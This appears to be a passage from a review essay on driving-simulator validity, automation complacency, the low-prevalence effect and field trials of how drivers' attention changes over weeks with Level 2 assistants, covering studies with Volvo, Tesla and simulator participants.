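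In *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity*, Himmels, Fischer and colleagues (2024) list inappropriate statistical methods and the quality and availability of real-world data among the hidden problems with calling a simulator "valid". Comparing the road with more than one simulator, as Himmels, Buchner and colleagues did in *Validity of Driver Assistance Systems in Driving Simulators* (2025), helps researchers separate limits specific to one simulator from those that simulators share.

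The simulator matched the road more closely on attention than on takeover time. In manual driving, people looked at the road ahead for almost exactly the same share of the time in both settings. When the automation was driving, they looked ahead less in both. The drop was larger on the road in Gothenburg, so the simulator got the direction of the change right but understated its size. The drop might be larger or smaller among ordinary owners, since the Gothenburg participants worked for Volvo and could see the head and shoulders of the person in the back, whom the researchers had described as a safety precaution.

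In the Gothenburg recordings, only 8% of the drivers' gaze was on the road one second after the request, because the alarm drew their eyes down to the message on the instrument panel. Their attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to its normal level. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that an earlier simulator study had found a similar recovery time for drivers who were looking away when the request came, so this simulator result also held on the road. Most researchers in the field have concentrated on takeover times, which don't measure this recovery.

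The results in the table differ most for emergencies, probably more because of how much warning drivers got than because of the simulator. In most simulator experiments, the request to take over and the obstacle appear at the same moment, so the driver has to look up, find the wheel and avoid a crash all at once. On the test track, the request came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the balloon, which came fully into view only 3 seconds before. By then, all 33 drivers who received a request had their hands on the wheel and had switched off the automation, and none of them crashed. A simulator study with the same early warning might well have had the same result.

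In an earlier test-track study by Victor and colleagues, drivers supervised a nearly perfect Level 2 assistant for half an hour and then met the same kind of obstacle with no alarm. About a third of them hit it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers in their own study did better because the takeover request told them they were now responsible for the car. But fifteen other drivers in that study, who had used only adaptive cruise control and so had been steering all along, also avoided the balloon without any alarm.

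Practice seems to speed up takeovers both in simulators and on the road. Simulator participants take over faster as an experiment goes on, and Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, found the same with twenty drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. They also found that automation had almost no effect on how people drove after taking back control. These were routine takeovers in congested traffic, so the results can't be used to predict how drivers would respond to a sudden obstacle at 120 km/h.

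Participants in road studies can also be atypical. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight Dutch driving assessors in a Wizard-of-Oz car in traffic jams and asked them to think aloud. The study had no simulator group. The assessors generally kept watching the traffic even though the instructions allowed them to look away, whereas the Volvo employees looked away more than half the time. The assessors were likely to be unusually watchful because they train driving examiners and had to describe what they saw to a researcher in the next seat.

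### Takeover times and UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation for motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for systems that can change lane during an emergency manoeuvre.

The regulation includes two mathematical models of a driver. They set a standard for the car's own driving and do not predict how quickly an owner will take over. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a summary from the European Commission's research centre, the models are meant to identify traffic situations in which an accident is preventable. The automated system must avoid an accident in those situations.

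Under the rules for takeovers, as Pipkorn and colleagues describe them, the car must make its request more insistent after 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, it starts a "minimum-risk manoeuvre" after 10 seconds at the earliest. On the test track, drivers took an average of 4.4 seconds to switch off the automation after the late request and 5.0 seconds after the early one. But three of the sixteen who received the early request needed ten seconds or more, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Two of the three had trouble with the buttons, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook.

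The manoeuvre is a sensible backup for people like these three. It does not help a driver who responds promptly, because the car's responsibility ends when the driver presses the buttons after 4 seconds. Judging by the recordings from Gothenburg, that driver will need about another 11 seconds to watch the road as closely as usual.

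## Can an hour in the laboratory reveal complacency?

A driver who has stopped checking an automated car may miss a failure that triggers no alarm. An hour in the laboratory, which is longer than the typical takeover experiment, is enough to make people check too little. But it is a poor predictor of how often they will miss failures later, mainly because real failures are much rarer than staged ones.

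### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

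For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than those with the changing one. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so a steady machine may make people complacent even if it is not very good.

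When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. A simulator study in which volunteers only supervise a driving assistant may therefore find no complacency.

The failures in this experiment were very common. For reliability to alternate every ten minutes, several malfunctions had to occur in each ten-minute block, far more than an airline would tolerate. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a study in which the automation failed only once, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Among people who had other tasks to do at the same time, and among those who had only a very simple display to watch, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. People who had only a complex display to watch did equally well early and late.

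In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising an automated system that searched three feeds and made only two errors. When the system raised a false alarm, 67% of them identified the error, but only 34% did when it missed a target. A miss is harder to notice because, unlike a false alarm, it doesn't draw people's attention to the error. The same is true when a driving assistant loses the lane without a warning.

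In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand over three sessions while watching several displays, and tested whether they would notice a single failure of the automation. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which also got worse as people gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding to check. In the dissertation behind this work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well overall.

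Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Some loss of attention appears in far less than an hour. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which people drove about six kilometres, which takes six minutes at 60 km/h. Drivers using automation rated their own situational awareness more highly than manual drivers did, but they travelled further before reacting to hazards, whether predictable, such as a car indicating, or sudden, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. A drive this short can't show whether the problem grows over weeks, and the drivers' high self-ratings suggest that asking owners about their attention would not help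 much.

Together these experiments are good evidence that people who supervise a steady, reliable machine while doing something else become worse at catching its failures, and that more experience with the machine does not eliminate the problem. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in real use, because even one failure in three sessions is far more frequent than the owner of a good driving assistant will experience.

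### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

The prevalence effect is the main reason to expect more misses in the field. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with people searching images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

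*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes several proposed reasons why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People may give up the search sooner, they may demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or their eyes may be drawn less to things that resemble one. Some misses in the laboratory are hasty key presses, which people correct if they get the chance. But haste does not explain the whole effect, since forcing people to wait before they answer does not eliminate it.

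*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared a laboratory with a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Each case went to only one of them. The added cases raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer.

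The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. False alarms were more common in the laboratory, at 27% of healthy cases compared with 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, but they argue that a cleaner experiment is impossible. If even 10% of the cases in a real clinic had cancer, the radiologists would immediately know that something was wrong, and nobody could afford to have them read thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues also argue that a rival explanation would have to account for radiologists performing worse when they believed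 they were treating real patients, even though one would expect motivation to make them perform better.

One such explanation is that calling a healthy woman back for more tests causes real worry and expense in a clinic but has no such consequences in the laboratory. Radiologists may therefore feel freer in the laboratory to call a case suspicious, which would lead them to miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms. Evans and colleagues found this pattern, so their study can't show how much of the difference was due to rarity alone. Whatever the cause, the laboratory figure was too low by a factor of 2.5, so this uncertainty hardly matters to someone who wants to predict a clinic's performance from a laboratory session.

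Many targets are much rarer than 1%. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed millions of searches in *Airport Scanner*, a phone game about finding forbidden items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Detection dropped by about the same number of percentage points each time an item became ten times rarer. We can't infer from a game how often professional screeners miss a weapon. But the result is worrying for anyone supervising a machine that can fail in dozens of ways, because each kind of failure may be extremely rare even if failures in general are not.

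The prevalence effect does not appear in every study. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, low prevalence did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Perhaps a driver would likewise notice a violent swerve, however rare. A slow drift towards the next lane is harder to spot, like a faint shadow on a mammogram, so drivers might miss it more often when it is rare.

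Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest another reason why laboratory studies produce too few misses. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 "probe" displays, each of which contained a T and ended with feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments showed that the probes worked by making the target seem more common and helped mainly with targets that looked like the probes.

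When a study stages frequent failures, participants come to expect them and learn what to look for, so they should be better at catching the next one than an owner who has never seen any. Being filmed in the laboratory may also help them. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect.

### The risk from rare failures

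The effect of rarity on safety is easiest to see in numbers. If we count each missed failure as one unit of harm, then

harm per hour = f × m(f)

where f is the number of failures per hour and m(f) is the chance that the driver misses one. The prevalence effect makes m(f) larger when f is smaller.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose, as before, that the carmaker's assistant loses the lane once in 500 hours on the road and once an hour in the simulator, but that volunteers now miss 5% of the simulated failures. Following the logarithmic pattern that Mitroff and Biggs found, let the chance of a miss rise by 10 percentage points each time failures become ten times rarer:

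m(f) = 0.05 + 0.10 × log₁₀(1/f)

| Failure rate | Chance of a miss | Missed failures per million hours | The same, if the chance stayed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour (simulator) | 5% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10 hours | 15% | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 500 hours (road) | 32% | 640 | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 hours (after an update) | 42% | 84 | 10 |

A carmaker that multiplied the simulator's miss rate by the road's failure rate would predict 100 missed failures per million hours, but the real number would be 640. The carmaker would also overestimate the benefit of the update, which makes failures ten times rarer but reduces missed failures by a factor of only 7.6.

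The update is still well worth having. It makes failures ten times rarer, while the chance of missing one can only roughly triple, from 32% to at most 100%. Some people conclude from research on complacency that a more reliable machine can be more dangerous, but this would require the chance of a miss to grow faster than failures became rarer. Reliability could still increase the danger in other ways, such as through behavioural adaptation.

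The true rate of missed failures can also be at most 20 times the carmaker's prediction, because drivers who missed every failure would miss 2,000 per million hours. A cautious regulator could assume this worst case and ask whether the car would be safe enough if nobody were watching.

The 10-percentage-point figure is the weakest part of the example, since it might be much smaller or larger for drivers than for people searching luggage. But Becker and colleagues cite two studies in which people were less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards were rare, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

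### Waiting for a failure

Researchers could avoid guessing at m(f) by observing drivers at the real failure rate, but at one failure per 500 hours, they would need an average of 10,000 hours of driving to observe 20 failures (20 × 500). Forty volunteers who each drove for an hour a day would take 250 days. If they missed six of the 20 failures, the estimated miss rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. After the update, the same volunteers would need almost seven years to encounter another 20 failures, and the carmaker would surely have changed the software again by then.

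A study with no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur at random at a rate of f per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−fn). This falls to 5% when fn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Forty faultless hours in a simulator show only that failures are rarer than one in 13 hours. Showing that they are rarer than one in 500 hours would take 1,500 faultless hours. Even then, researchers would not know whether drivers would notice a failure, because none would have occurred.

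Evans and colleagues avoided the wait by planting known cases in real work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. They suggest hospitals could do this routinely to check the quality of their readings. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. This is much harder with cars, because a planted failure on a public road could kill someone.

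Most researchers instead stage an error for every participant, and recent experiments with AI advice do the same. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers one exercise to grade. It came with a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was obviously wrong because the answers deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and told the others that an AI system had.

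When the proposed grade was too low, the teachers' own grades differed from the correct grade by an average of 1.4 points if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from the AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this difference by 22%. When the proposed grade was too high, the label had no significant effect.

These teachers had no history with the AI system, so the experiment measured the beliefs about AI that they brought with them. Complacency that develops through use would add to the effect of those beliefs, or might replace it. The teachers also corrected only about half of the error when it came from a colleague, so a large part of their failure to correct it was unrelated to automation. Every teacher saw a wrong grade, whereas someone who checks hundreds of AI grades, nearly all of them right, has a much more tedious job.

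The same caution applies to remedies. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier conclusion that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, since a warning may reduce a bias without removing it. But the participants did the task soon after the warning. A doctor who reads the same warning on the first day of work may well have stopped thinking about it after six months of correct advice.

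### When checking less is reasonable

The researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even a perfect supervisor will miss some failures. To show that someone is complacent, a study has to show that they check less often than the best strategy requires.

A simple model illustrates how the best strategy depends on the failure rate. Suppose an operator checks a gauge every T hours, each check costs c in time and effort, and a failure costs k for every hour that it goes unnoticed. Failures occur f times per hour and go unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the total cost per hour is

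C = c/T + f × k × T/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/(fk)). If failures become 100 times rarer, the operator should check one-tenth as often and will take ten times as long, on average, to notice a failure. An experimenter who counts a failure as a miss if it goes unnoticed for a minute would then record a higher miss rate, even though the operator was checking as often as they should.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied this kind of reasoning to data from earlier flight simulations in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. In their model of the task, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than others, which seems to suggest complacency. But their checking became more efficient over time, while complacency should have made it less so.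 The gauge model also differs from this one on whether reliability should affect checking at all, so a verdict of "complacent" depends a good deal on the model used.

The gauge model fits driving badly. The harm from an unnoticed fuel pump fault may grow steadily, but a car that has left its lane can hit something within seconds, and checking after that is too late. Answering messages behind the wheel of a car that almost never fails may be reasonable from a selfish point of view, but it also endangers the cyclist in the next lane, who gets none of the benefit. Whether the driver's inattention was rational doesn't affect the predicted harm, because f × m(f) is the same either way. It matters more for the choice of remedy, because training might help drivers who overestimate the machine but would do little for drivers who know the failure rate and accept the risk.

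People in short experiments also probably have too little evidence to justify relaxing. By the 3/n rule, after 20 minutes without a failure they can rule out only failure rates above about nine an hour. Even an owner who has driven for 500 hours without a failure can rule out only rates above about one in 167 hours. Their trust may be correct, but if so it came from the manufacturer, other people or luck, because their own experience can't support it.

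To distinguish calibrated trust from complacency, researchers need to record where people look as well as which failures they miss. They can then test whether people check more often when the real risk is higher. A driver with calibrated trust should look at the road more often in fog, where the lane markings have worn away, and after an update that makes the assistant worse, while a complacent driver would look no more often than before.

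*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes a test of this last kind. Sixty people used a decision aid that was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. In some conditions, its reliability then fell, unannounced, by 5 or 10 percentage points. Over 100 decisions, a 10-point drop raises the expected number of errors from 25 to 35 for the weaker aid, and from 10 to 20 for the better one. The drop should be easier to spot in the better aid, because its error count normally varies less (a standard deviation of 3.0, against 4.3). But once people had used the aids for a while, it took a larger drop to make them report a problem with the better one.

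This looks like complacency, because people noticed less than they could have from the evidence. But some may have noticed the change and thought the aid was still good enough. Even after dropping from 90% to 80% accuracy, it was more accurate than the aid that worked as usual at 75%, and each participant had used both.

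## What happens to drivers' attention over weeks with a driving assistant?

In the laboratory, people who supervise a steady machine get worse at catching its failures. To see whether something similar happens on the road, researchers have lent people cars with Level 2 assistants, filmed them driving for a month or two and compared the later weeks with the first. The three most detailed trials are American and use recordings made between 2016 and 2023. In all three, at least some drivers paid less attention to driving as the weeks passed, but it is much less clear how much of the change the assistant caused.

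### A month in a borrowed Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 people in the Boston area who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system intended mainly for motorways. Participants received about 90 minutes of training, and the researchers then told them to drive the car as they would their own and use the assistant whenever they liked.

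Cameras filmed the drivers, and analysts noted every "visual-manual" activity, such as handling a phone, pressing buttons on the car's screen or steering wheel, eating, grooming and reading. The analysis covered only driving on motorways and similar roads at speeds above 25 mph (40 km/h). Volvo's dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers split the participants into those who drove before either update (group A), between the two (group B) and after both (group C).

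The table shows the share of driving time that each group spent on visual-manual activities. The hours are totals for the whole group.

| Group | Weeks | Manual driving | With Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
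| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were only about half as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it, so a trial that ended then would have produced reassuring results for these groups. Over the next two weeks, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in both groups and exceeded distraction in manual driving. The share of time that group A drove with both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist also rose, from 0.5% to 6.2%. Drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist throughout the month, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually.

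The reversal is less solid than these percentages suggest, because they come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of 36 minutes, so 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction. Group A's 18.8% is about 11 minutes. Nearly all of group B's distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities, while use of phones and screens fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. One or two people who had breakfast on the way to work could account for most of the increase.

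Reagan and colleagues also compared the odds of distraction (the chance of being distracted divided by the chance of not being) with Pilot Assist and in manual driving. In group A, the odds with Pilot Assist were 0.51 times those in manual driving at first (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.51) and 1.21 times later (0.84 to 1.76). Both intervals include 1, so neither difference was significant. In group B, the ratio rose from 0.66 (0.26 to 1.70) to 3.32 (2.03 to 5.45), and only the later figure was significant. Among the groups that changed their behaviour, there is decent evidence that Pilot Assist was associated with more distraction in group B, and hardly any that it was ever associated with less in either group.

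The same team first reported this pattern in 2021, from an earlier version of group A's data, so group A's results are not new evidence for it. Group B was the first new test, and it showed the same pattern despite the different software.

Group C is harder to interpret because it differed from the other groups in so many ways. According to a researcher who test-drove the car, the first software update kept the automatic steering working in places where it used to drop out, such as curves and motorway exits. The second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers also changed the recruitment rules, and group C drove more than twice as many hours as either of the others. In training, groups A and B heard mostly Volvo's scripts, which emphasised the system's limits, while group C heard about its potential benefits and watched a researcher use it. A carmaker's sales staff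 would probably describe the system more as group C's training did.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that group C's drivers may have been distracted so early because they drove so much on roads where the system performs well. The hours in the table fit this explanation. The average driver in group A used Pilot Assist for about 16 minutes of usable film over the whole month, while the average driver in group C used it for two hours in the first fortnight. If habits depend on hours of use rather than the number of days that have passed, group C may have gone through a cautious stage in its first few days, which a two-week average would hide.

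This would also bring the road results closer to the laboratory results. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulated cockpit, people with constant automation were much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes. Group A took a month to do that much assisted driving. Some people in the field trial therefore had less practice than the laboratory's volunteers, so it may be a mistake to treat the laboratory study as a measure of the first hour and the field trial as a measure of the long run.

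### Before and after six weeks of commuting

Tests on real roads have often found little difference between manual and assisted driving among people new to the automation. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, for example, drivers said that they could relax with the automation on, but that they did not do more things unrelated to driving. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) suspected that novelty might be keeping such drivers alert, so they tested the same people twice in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*.

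Researchers recruited 30 people around Salt Lake City who had never used a Level 2 system. Each drove one of five car models, including two Teslas, a Volvo and a Nissan. In the first test, participants drove on a straight, busy motorway and a winding one through the mountains, driving each once manually and once with automation. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

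During the tests, a device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. People press more slowly when driving takes up more of their mental capacity. The average response times were as follows.

| Road | Session | Manual | Automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway | Before commuting | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
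| Straight motorway | After commuting | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Mountain motorway | Before commuting | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| Mountain motorway | After commuting | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

At first, drivers responded more slowly with automation on both roads. If automation simply made driving easier, they would be expected to respond faster. After the weeks of commuting, the difference had more than halved on the straight motorway but had barely changed in the mountains. Strayer and colleagues concluded that drivers may pay more attention to the road with automation than without it, and that practice reduces this extra attention where driving is easy.

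That reading is reasonable, but a slow response shows only that a driver is busy, not what they are busy with. A beginner who keeps glancing at the dashboard to check that the assistant is still on would also be slow to press the button. Some of the later improvement may just mean that people had learned to operate the assistant, which is harmless. At the end, drivers were still slower with automation than without it, even on the easy road.

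The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), using one frequency band as a measure of mental effort and another as a measure of visual engagement. Neither differed between manual and assisted driving, and neither changed after the weeks of commuting. If practice had made drivers much less attentive, these measures might have shown it. But the EEG may not have been sensitive enough, since the measure of effort did not differ even between the mountain road and the straight one.

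An experimenter sat in the car during both tests, but on the commutes the drivers were alone and cameras filmed them. The commute study was unusually well designed. Each week, the researchers chose one day at random on which the driver was not to use the assistant. They compared it with another day that week with similar weather, when the driver was free to use it or not. To avoid bias, the people coding the films first worked with tape over the part of the monitor that showed whether the assistant was on.

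As the weeks passed, drivers sent more text messages, used their smartphones more and fidgeted more. In cars that issued warnings, the warnings became more frequent, which also suggests that drivers grew more relaxed about supervising the automation. In surveys, participants said they were increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander while the automation was on.

However, side activities also increased in manual driving, and Strayer and colleagues found no sign that they increased faster with the assistant. (Their table marks such a difference as significant for all side activities combined, with p = 0.03, but the test statistic beside it, F = 1.18, corresponds to a p of about 0.3, so this is probably a misprint.) The researchers suggest that people had simply become more comfortable doing other things in these particular cars.

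Whether drivers were more distracted with the assistant depended on the comparison. They texted more and did more side activities overall with it on than when they had chosen to drive manually. But compared with days when they were not allowed to use it, listening to the radio was the only side activity that was clearly more common with the assistant.

This is probably because people used the assistant less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when they would also be more inclined to leave the phone alone. Comparing assisted with manual driving on an ordinary day therefore partly means comparing easy driving with hard driving. A sample of 30 drivers may be too small to detect a difference on the no-assistant days, but the lack of a significant one suggests that the usual comparison makes assistants look worse than they are.

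The Volvo trial has this weakness too, because its drivers also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist. Their choices could explain part of the gap between assisted and manual driving in any one fortnight. They less naturally explain why distraction with Pilot Assist tripled from one fortnight to the next, unless drivers had meanwhile learned to save the assistant for the easiest stretches.

### Learning when the car will complain

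Most Level 2 cars try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, examined how people respond to them over time. Fourteen people with no experience of partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot did not watch the driver's eyes. It treated a driver as attentive if they turned the steering wheel slightly or used the scroll buttons on it. The reminders escalated in stages:

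1. A small icon and a flashing blue light appear on the central screen, with no sound.
2. After about 15 seconds without a response, the car sounds a short tone.
3. The single tone becomes two tones, soon afterwards.
4. A continuous alarm sounds, the car slows down, and the driver cannot use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip.

The car could skip stages of a reminder. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which ended at the silent first stage. Reminders that ended there rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers were locked out of Autopilot nine times in the first week and once in the last. One person was responsible for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

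Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car did anything unpleasant. They took more breaks from driving but cut each one short. In the periods around silent reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen was 9 points higher. Once a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than in the first week. Adaptation to warnings was also one of four main themes in the interviews with sixty Australian drivers reported in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*.

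Drivers responded to the reminders from the start, and in the fourth week they still nudged the wheel when the light flashed. By then, though, some drivers seem to have been using the light as a timer. A one-hour test would be a poor way to discover this, and a carmaker could truthfully report that the reminders worked.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road and to the screen, a side effect that a short test would have shown. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder but only 56% of the time during it. The takeover alarms in the Gothenburg recordings had the same effect.

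But a reminder doesn't always mean the driver was inattentive. In about half of the silent reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after, so their figures cannot show how attention changed over whole trips. The decline in escalated reminders is based on only 72 cases, 38 of them in the first week.

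### Autopilot owners who stayed vigilant

Some researchers who filmed drivers are more optimistic. In 2019, Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported on people who drove their own Teslas. Strayer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that drivers keep monitoring the road safely with Level 2 automation on. They use the MIT group's term "functional vigilance" for how drivers switch automation on and off as the demands of the road change, and they think the commuters in their own study did the same.

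This is not good evidence that attention lasts. If researchers install the cameras after an owner has settled into a routine, attention may look steady because it has already declined. To detect a decline, they also need recordings from the first weeks. Owners also chose and paid for the system, so they may be more or less attentive than borrowers.

The other problem is that drivers can be attentive enough to handle everyday mistakes but not rare failures. A driver who has to correct the car several times a week has many chances to learn where it makes mistakes. That driver may handle every worn lane marking on the way to work but not be looking when the car fails to brake for a stationary lorry, which may happen once in several years.

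Later recordings of Tesla drivers were also less encouraging. According to Reagan and colleagues, Morando and colleagues found in 2021 that drivers spent more time looking down or inside the car with Autopilot on, and drove hands-free much more than the Boston participants did. Morando's team was also from MIT, and the Volvo and Tesla trials both used recordings from MIT's long-running project on vehicle technology. The disagreement therefore probably has more to do with how the studies define vigilance than with differences between the drivers. Someone can look away from the road more often than before and still take over whenever the car needs it, at least during the recorded period.

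### Cars that watch the driver's eyes

Nearly all the cars in these trials monitored attention through the steering wheel. Newer systems increasingly use a camera that follows the driver's gaze. In countries that apply UN Regulation 171, new types of Level 2 car must detect when a driver looks away. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these newer systems, but in a simulator in Munich rather than on the road.

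Forty-five people each made five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, with a day or two between drives. The car steered, braked and obeyed traffic lights by itself, and drivers could take their hands off the wheel. It warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any 30 seconds. For 22 drivers, the assistant worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. The other 23 had to take over five times in every drive, each time after a warning.

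With the eye monitor running, drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time in all five drives. But their individual glances away tended to get longer over the first four drives, especially among drivers with the perfect assistant. Nkusi and colleagues did not test this trend statistically, so it could be due to chance. If the trend is real, it resembles what happened with the Tesla reminders, because in both cases drivers stayed within the limits the car enforced and changed their behaviour where it set none.

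In the fifth drive, the glances became shorter again. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that participants knew it was the last session and expected something unusual. Orne called such cues demand characteristics. They were a problem here because the researchers had planned their surprise for that session, and participants may have been on guard for it.

About 19 minutes into that drive, the assistant did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or to a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it, and gave no warning. A driver travelling at 30 km/h had nearly six seconds between the sign and the barrier, plenty of time for someone who is watching to react. Two of the 22 drivers whose assistant had worked perfectly until then hit the barrier, as did one of the 23 who were used to taking over. The drivers who were used to taking over reacted significantly sooner.

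This supports the idea that regular interruptions keep drivers involved, although the researchers ran the two groups in different seasons and did not assign people to them at random. It doesn't show that repeated use made anyone slower, because no participants met the barrier on their first drive. Molloy and Parasuraman's laboratory study did compare early and late failures. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that a single session is not enough to evaluate a Level 2 system, but the Volvo trial supports that conclusion better than the collisions in their own study do.

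### Complacency, a familiar car or forgotten cameras

There are at least three reasons why drivers might do more things other than driving after a few weeks. They may have become complacent about the assistant. They may have got used to the car, so that finding the right button no longer takes thought and they have attention to spare for other things. Or they may have stopped thinking about the cameras and gone back to what they do when nobody is watching.

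Strayer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have driven more cautiously because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect) and because the car wasn't theirs. Being filmed evidently doesn't restrain everyone. One of the Boston drivers repeatedly steered with a leg at over 55 mph, and the Tesla driver with 12 lockouts was filmed during all of them. But more self-conscious people may well have left their phones alone for the first week or two.

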